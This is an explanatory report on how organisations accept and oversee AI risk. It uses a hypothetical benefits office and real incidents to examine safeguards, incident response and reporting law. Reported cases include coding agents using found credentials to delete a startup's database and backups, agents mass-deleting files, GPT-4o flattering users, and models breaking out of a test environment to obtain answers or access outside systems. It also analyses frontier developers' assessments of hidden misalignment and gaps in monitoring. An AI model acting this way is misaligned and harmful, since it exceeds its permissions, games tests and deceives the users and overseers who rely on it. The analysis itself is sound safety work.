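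The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a cut-off at that limit could have prevented almost all the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It could also have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

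The benefits office could use a similar cut-off. Its system normally refuses about 160 people a day. If software held all further refusals once the day's count reached 200, chance alone would almost never trigger the cut-off, but an update that refused everyone would trigger it within hours. The update that raises the error rate to 1% would add only about seven refusals a day, so the office would still need its audit to find it.

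Knight tried to repair its system with a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the software. A rollback is often the quickest remedy for a bad update, but the old version may no longer suit current conditions. If the income threshold has risen since the office last used the old version, a rollback would restore the old threshold. The office should therefore test the rollback before it installs the new version.

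A rollback also does not withdraw letters already in the post. If the office records which version made each decision, staff can find the applications that the faulty version refused and decide them again.

### Limits on permissions

Sometimes the damage is complete before anyone can react. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database (the live data a business runs on) of a startup called PocketOS. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the deletion took nine seconds, and the agent then generated an apology.

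*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives more detail, but it is a post on a programmers' community site and a weaker source than a news report or the company's own account. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the database, then deleted it and the backups.

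Nobody stopped the agent, and people could discover the deletion only after it was over. The customers seem to have been lucky. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and reports that the data loss was temporary.

No alarm would have helped, because nobody can read a warning, understand it and respond in nine seconds. A request for approval would have been a weak safeguard as well, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. It is more reliable to make the damaging action impossible, or to make it reversible:

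- The agent's own key can work only on a test copy of the database, with all other keys stored where the agent cannot read them.
- Backups can sit in a separate account that none of the agent's keys can open.
- A command to delete live data can take effect only after a day, during which a person can cancel it.

These limits make the agent less useful, because an engineer has to make some changes that the agent could have made in seconds. The delay is worth accepting where a mistake could destroy a company's records.

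A rate limit, which caps how many actions a system can take in a given time, helps when harm builds up through many small steps. In September 2026, another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). At that rate, nearly 480 files a second, a cap of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped the agent in less than a quarter of a second. But a rate limit offers little protection if a single command can delete a whole database.

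Permissions also matter when nobody is supervising. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). An agent with read-only access to the finished files could not have erased them.

The benefits system needs permission only to read applications and propose decisions, not to delete documents, change the income threshold or post letters. A separate program could post a refusal only after both reviewers had recorded their decisions, so that the AI system could not send a letter without them even if it malfunctioned.

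### Shutting down with a tested fallback

If staff do not know which cases a fault affects, they may have to stop the whole system. This is safe only if a fallback is ready to take over. Stopping may not be enough to keep a driverless car safe. In Wuhan, for example, Apollo Go robotaxis halted on freeways.

If the benefits office shut the system down completely, caseworkers would have to decide applications themselves. If each decision took half an hour, 4,000 applications a week would take 2,000 hours, or about 60 full-time staff. The office has about seven reviewers, four for the first review and three for the second, so a backlog of several thousand applications would build up within two weeks.

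If the fault does not affect approvals, the office could instead stop only the refusals. Deciding those 800 cases a week by hand would take about 12 people. The seven reviewers would have no refusals to review, so they could decide about 467 of the cases. The backlog would grow by about 333 a week unless the office could call on five more trained people at short notice.

When staff shut down the system, they also have to stop the processes around it. The system refuses applicants whose payslips have not arrived within 14 days. If the 14 days keep counting during a shutdown, the system could refuse hundreds of people as soon as someone switches it back on.

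The office can find such problems by practising. One day every three months, it could stop the refusals without warning the caseworkers, have them decide the day's 160 or so cases by hand, and time the work. On the same day, technicians could restore the applicants' records from a backup onto a spare computer to check that the backup works, and confirm that the AI system has no permission to delete it.

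## Handling incidents and reopening the decision

Suppose the faulty update runs for four weeks before anyone at the benefits office notices. In that time the AI system wrongly refuses 160 people. The two reviews catch 128 of these errors, but the other 32 people receive letters refusing them money they are entitled to. At the usual rate of one in ten, only about three of them will appeal.

The office should respond in this order:

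1. Staff contain the harm by holding every refusal that has not gone out. They can do this before they know the cause.
2. Technicians copy the faulty version, its settings and its logs, then return to the previous version. A rollback could otherwise destroy the evidence.
3. Staff find everyone affected, including those who did not appeal.
4. They tell these people what happened.
5. They correct the decisions, pay the missing money and compensate people for other losses.
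6. Investigators establish what caused the errors and why they continued for a month.
7. The director decides whether the original risk acceptance still stands.

Some steps can overlap. An applicant who faces eviction needs her money before the investigation is over.

### Finding and repaying people who never complained

Staff could find the wrongful refusals by rereading all of the roughly 3,200 files that ended in a refusal letter. At half an hour each, this would take the office's seven reviewers about seven weeks. A faster method is to run the month's 16,000 applications through the previous version of the software and pick out those that only the new version refused, which would be about 144. Reviewers had already overturned about 115 of these refusals, which leaves 29 people to repay.

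This search misses the people whom both versions would wrongly refuse, about three in four weeks. Their cases are among the 40 errors a year that the office had already accepted, but they need the money as much as the others do. The office could write to everyone it refused that month and offer a recheck. It should not rely on this offer to reach the other 29, because people who did not appeal may not reply to it either.

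When the office writes to the 29, it should admit the mistake and give the correct decision and the payment date. Nobody should have to apply again, or search for old payslips as many people did under Robodebt. If a letter comes back undelivered, the applicant may have lost her home, so staff should try to reach her another way before they close the file. They also have to correct the refusal wherever the office has shared it, for example with the department that provides free school meals.

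Compensation covers the losses that the delay caused, such as bank charges or an eviction, and is separate from the missed benefit, which the office owed from the start. If the office pays a fixed sum automatically, the payment will reach people who would never file a claim. That sum will be too small for someone who was evicted, so staff need to assess larger losses individually. The office assumes that each error causes €8,000 of harm, so compensating all 32 people at that rate would cost €256,000, which is more than a year of second reviews costs.

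### Looking past "human error"

Two reviewers upheld each of the 32 refusals. An investigator could stop there, blame human error and recommend more training. But the office had planned for its reviews to miss a fifth of all errors, and they missed a fifth. The investigator should therefore look at the other controls. Suppose the findings are these:

| Control | What should have happened | What went wrong |
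|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | A new version voids the risk acceptance, so refusals stop until the director signs again | The software company installed the update overnight, and its contract did not require notice |
| Count of overrides | The analyst sees correct overrides rise from about three a week to 32 | Nobody was confirming overrides, so the rise was partly hidden among about 80 mistaken ones |
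| Weekly audit | An alarm goes off in the first week, with a probability of 87.7% | Managers had moved the senior caseworkers to other work, and nobody did the audit |

Investigators could have suspected from the figures alone that the audit was not being done properly. If it had been, the chance of missing the fault four weeks in a row would have been about 1 in 4,300. Now that investigators have found that nobody did the audit, they should ask why managers could cancel it without anyone's approval. If the office disciplines the reviewers but still lets managers cancel the audit this way, the next faulty update could also run for a month.

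Individuals can still be at fault. A manager who recorded audits that never took place would have deceived the director, and redesigning the controls would not excuse that.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not been told it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

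The office can test for this hindsight bias by putting one of the 32 files among ordinary refusals and giving them to caseworkers who do not know about the incident. If most uphold that refusal in the usual ten minutes, the original reviewers were probably not careless.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed training that focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also explained why the company's checks had failed.

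The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by ratings and preferences, and people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. So the same preference that could distort the model's training could also make its A/B test results look better.

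No pre-launch test specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, had a section against sycophancy.

Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

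OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hindsight may make the testers' unease look more important than it was. An investigator judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch because of it would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticise, because OpenAI already knew about the risk and had rules against the behaviour.

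OpenAI said it would make several changes to its release process:

- It would block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

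These changes address both the fault in training and the checks that failed, but neither account describes an attempt to find or help users who had acted on the model's advice. Finding them would have been much harder than finding 32 benefit applicants, because OpenAI had no list of wrong decisions.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for these plans.

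Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

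California's SB 53 sets deadlines for developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident". Counsel Stack's copy of the law lists these deadlines.

| Incident | Who reports, and to whom | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: most serious incidents | The provider, to the national authority | 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU: a death | The same | 10 days |
| EU: a widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days |
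| California: a critical safety incident | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California: an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines are outer limits. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the system probably caused the incident, and they can send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate timetable, which, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

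A deployer such as the benefits office must tell the provider about serious incidents. It should do so quickly, because the provider's 15 days can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If the office waited ten days to tell the software company, the company might have only five left.

It is doubtful whether the company would have to report the month of wrongful refusals. Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, gives a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction. A tenfold rise in wrongful refusals would seem to fit that description. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), a breach of fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if it is significant and large-scale. Thirty-two people may be too few to meet that test,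 unless one of them also suffered serious harm to her health.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products that fall under EU safety law. But the rule that classifies a benefits system as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so the company may have no duty to report before then. The office can write that duty into its contract.

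SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. An investigator would want much more detail. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

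The law can also fail to cover serious events that did little measurable damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) argue that California's SB 53 may not have required a report. Three of its four categories of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates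 AI Incident Reporting*) think the incident was reportable under the EU Act but that future ones may not be.

### Near misses and missing reports

The aviation industry collects safety reports before anyone is hurt. In the US, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports and has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties, but except in cases involving accidents or crimes, it generally waives them for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

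The AI laws give people less reason to be open. A company that reports under Article 73 reports to an authority that can take action against it, so it has an incentive to interpret "serious incident" narrowly. California's reports are confidential, but other developers will learn little from an aggregated summary. In aviation, anyone can read NASA's anonymised reports individually. But voluntary reports can't replace compulsory ones. People choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Aviation therefore requires operators to report accidents separately.

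The benefits office could treat every wrongful refusal that its reviewers catch as a near miss. In a normal year reviewers would catch 160 and miss 40, so staff would have four times as many near misses to learn from as missed refusals. Caseworkers should be able to report near misses to someone who does not assess their performance.

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches the public databases. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the global data as incomplete and under-reported, but gives no estimate of how much is missing. It cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. An organisation can't report errors it never notices, and the people affected often don't know that AI was involved. If the benefits office had counted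 only appeals, it would have recorded about three wrongful refusals that month instead of 32.

### When to reopen the acceptance

An acceptance should lapse when the reasons for it no longer hold, even if nobody has been harmed. Five kinds of finding should reopen the decision:

| Finding | Example at the benefits office | What happens until there is a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| A broken assumption | The second review catches a quarter of the remaining errors instead of half, so 60 a year go uncorrected | Refusals stop, or the office adds a safeguard |
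| A new group exposed | Self-employed people start applying, and the tests did not include their accounts | Caseworkers decide these applications |
| Greater scale | Applications rise to 250,000 a year, so 50 errors go uncorrected | Caseworkers decide the additional applications |
| A model update | The company releases a new version | The office keeps the old version |
| A cheaper safeguard | The price of a third review falls from €200,000 to €150,000 a year | The system keeps running, with a deadline for the decision |

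In the last case, the system is no more dangerous than before, but at the new price a third review would cost €7,500 for each error it prevents. That is less than the assumed harm from an error, so the office can no longer reject the review as too expensive.

EU law has a similar rule for cases that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, closes because a company has made binding commitments. The AI Office may reopen such a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

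The AI Act's test for software changes, "substantial modification", is narrower than the office's. TRENDS Research points out that the term's meaning is unclear and that providers decide whether a change qualifies. A change that seems minor to the company could still affect everyone with a particular kind of payslip.

The office's acceptance became void on the day of the update, which led to a month of wrongful refusals. Going back to the old version would not restore it, because the incident also exposed weaknesses in the monitoring. In a new acceptance, the director should require notice of every update and a halt to refusals if the staff miss an audit. The incident also provides the first live evidence that the two reviews together catch 80% of errors, but only for the kind of error this fault caused. The director may want to defend the first decision, so it helps that the auditor also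 reports to the director's superior.

### When every incident adds a rule

Adding a rule is an easy way for managers to show that they have responded to an incident. Suppose the office introduces a checklist that takes three minutes for each refusal. At 800 refusals a week, this comes to 40 hours a week, or €80,000 a year at €40 an hour. If each error causes €8,000 of harm, the checklist would have to prevent ten errors a year to justify its cost, or about three with a disproportion factor of three.

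If the office hires nobody for this work, the three minutes come out of the first reviewer's ten minutes per file. If that reduces the first review's catch rate from 60% to 50%, and the checklist doesn't offset any of the reduction, uncorrected refusals rise from 40 a year to 50.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that were extremely hard to force open. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times. Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, dropped that rule in 2017, partly because it meant opening the door more often. The crash shows that a safeguard against one threat can make another harder to stop, but not that the stronger doors were a mistake, since they may well have prevented hijackings.

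The office should therefore examine a new rule as carefully as a new piece of software. Staff can look for hazards the rule might create, use planted errors to test whether it helps, and set a date when it expires unless someone presents evidence that it works. Often they can change the system's design instead of adding a rule. For example, if the software company cannot install an update without the office's approval, reviewers don't need a checklist for spotting bad updates.

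## How frontier AI developers accept and oversee risk

The benefits office can count its wrongful refusals and compare the count with a limit. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can't do this for the harm they fear most, which is a catastrophe such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. No model has caused one, so there is no failure rate to measure. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below one in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The developer also chooses how much of this risk to accept, although most of the people a catastrophe could harm have nothing to do with the company.

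### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support.

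Commitment 4 of the Code deals with accepting risk. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must:

1. Define risk tiers for each systemic risk. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable, and justify that method.
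3. Apply the tiers with a safety margin.
4. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Developers must use tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

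The safety margin allows for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking tasks, and its model scores 52%. If earlier tests understated similar models by up to ten points, the true figure could be as high as 62%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

The Code's main weakness is that it sets no maximum level of risk. Each developer chooses its own, and one in a hurry could set it high. CSET replies that a developer that has fixed its criteria beforehand can't adjust its tolerance when a finished model is waiting for release. Before the Code, according to assessments that CSET cites, almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk.

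A developer can change its risk acceptance criteria between one model and the next. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires it to record what it changed and why, and to give the AI Office the full new version within five business days. The regulator can therefore see the changes, but the public often can't, because developers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

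### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has gone further than the Code in publishing its reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the position as of 15 July and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

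Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's processing includes something that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. For example, a model could hold back effort on safety research, help a future misaligned model, copy itself out of the company's control or undermine decisions in a major government. Anthropic's assessment focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

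Anthropic sorts misalignment in two ways. It is known if staff have reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. It is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for staff to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the ratings:

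| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share that safeguards would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm | Low, taken together with the chance | Low |

Anthropic accepts that its models sometimes misbehave, but thinks they were mostly trying too hard to complete a task in the known cases. The middle row depends almost entirely on the first factor. If severe misalignment were pervasive and nobody had found it, the company's checks would already have failed, so it would be odd to rely on them to limit the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

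The table leaves out deliberately engineered misalignment and harm through any pathway other than the eight listed. Anthropic rates both risks low. It argues that the second is low because staff thought hard about what could go wrong and identified these eight pathways. Mowshowitz replies that a developer's success against the dangers it prepared for is poor evidence about dangers it did not prepare for. The benefits office could use shadow running to estimate how much its hazard list missed, but nobody can do that for catastrophes.

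Based on these ratings, the risk through the eight pathways is very low, but Anthropic rates it "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. In its later assessment of another model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Whether Anthropic would have noticed

Most of the argument depends on the first of the report's eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Staff have found no severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if they would have found any that existed.

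Suppose, for illustration, that staff initially think there is a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment, then search for it and find nothing. If *d* is the chance that the search would have revealed any such misalignment, the remaining chance is 0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

| Chance that the search would have revealed it | Chance that it exists although staff found nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
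| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |

Finding nothing is nearly conclusive if the search was good, but staff learn little from it if the search was poor. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models did badly at complex reasoning without writing it down, at omitting things from their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

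Events in the summer of 2026 tested the related assumption that staff notice misbehaviour a model does not hide. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth incident in August, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

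These incidents don't show that a model hid anything, and the wider scan is reassuring about misbehaviour of the same kind. But one incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the evidence was in the company's own files. The wider scan also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first check had flagged, and Claude could share blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

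This weakens another step in the argument. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would usually have to try many times before causing catastrophic harm, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. That chance would be zero if all 30 attempts took place where there was no monitoring.

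### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

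The reason a model is rated low-risk matters as much as the rating, because it affects whether the rating is likely to hold for later models. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that protection weakens as models become more capable. Effective safeguards, by contrast, might also protect people from the next model.

Another reason for caution is that safeguards that work in tests give no protection while they are switched off. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

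METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, from February 2026, about the risk of models automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR instead.

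### Models that developers held back

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have decided against releasing a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

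This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a launch at a company with a strong commercial reason to go ahead, but weaker evidence that the standard was strict enough. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the standard was, how far the model fell short of it, and whether its successor passed the same tests.

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model was specialised for internal work, so safety may not have been the reason for withholding it.

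Keeping a model inside the company leaves much of the risk in place. Several of Anthropic's eight risk pathways involve its own research and computer systems, and the company considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely than harm from internal use. The Code requires a report to the AI Office before a model is placed on the market, so a model that never goes on sale may not need one. However, the Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk does cover development and internal use.

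In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

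OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report does not show how common these fears are, because worried employees have more reason to speak to a journalist. But the engineers who warned of danger before Challenger's last flight did not have conclusive data either, and a developer should have a way to record such objections and answer them before it proceeds.

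### Limits on capability

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

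They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. To calculate perplexity, a tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that came next, averages −ln *p*, and raises *e* to the power of that average. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

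Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

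Kaplan raises serious objections to the measure. The benefits office would have the same problem if it set a limit on the number of complaints instead of wrongful refusals, because managers could meet the limit by making it harder to complain. A mixture of tests would be harder to game, but developers would have to keep replacing tests that models had mastered.

Even a perfect measure would not settle who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If each developer decides for itself, the proposal has the same weakness as the Code. The proposal's advantage is that competitors would face the same limit at the same time, which would make it easier for any of them to stop.

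### How these practices compare with ordinary risk acceptance

The benefits office needs a criterion set in advance, independent review, someone with the authority to refuse, and a date or event that ends the acceptance of risk. Frontier developers only partly meet these requirements.

Frontier AI developers have criteria for accepting risk, but these criteria change. In the August report, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. He thinks they should usually keep to the original threshold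 anyway, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why a limit should not apply.

Anthropic's current policy also drops an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which tests will matter in a year. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by Mowshowitz, concludes that the policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time.

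The ratings are also too vague to compare with a numerical limit like HSE's, since "low" could mean a chance of one in 100 or one in a million a year. A precise number would be mostly guesswork, but a range would at least show how much risk the company was accepting. Anthropic could also state which rating would make it stop, because otherwise a change from "very low" to "low" need not affect any decision.

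Independent review has improved quickly. METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

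Assessors with better access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR's published criticisms suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but they don't give it any power to stop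 a model.

That power remains mostly with the developers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not, according to Mowshowitz. The Code asks developers to describe whether outsiders influenced a decision to proceed, but does not require outsiders to agree. In the US military, a user representative must agree before a serious risk is accepted, but people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have no equivalent representative.

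The Code has stronger rules on when risk acceptance expires. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, much like the "void if" entry in the benefits office's record. They must also reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss that suggests the risk has become unacceptable.

AI developers can release new models in much less than twelve months. Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, in the three months between the date that the August report describes and the publication of METR's October review. If a developer accepts a risk because its models have limited capabilities, that acceptance should lapse as soon as a more capable model is in use, inside or outside the company. To apply that rule, the developer has to be able to measure increases in capability. Anthropic wrote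 that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".
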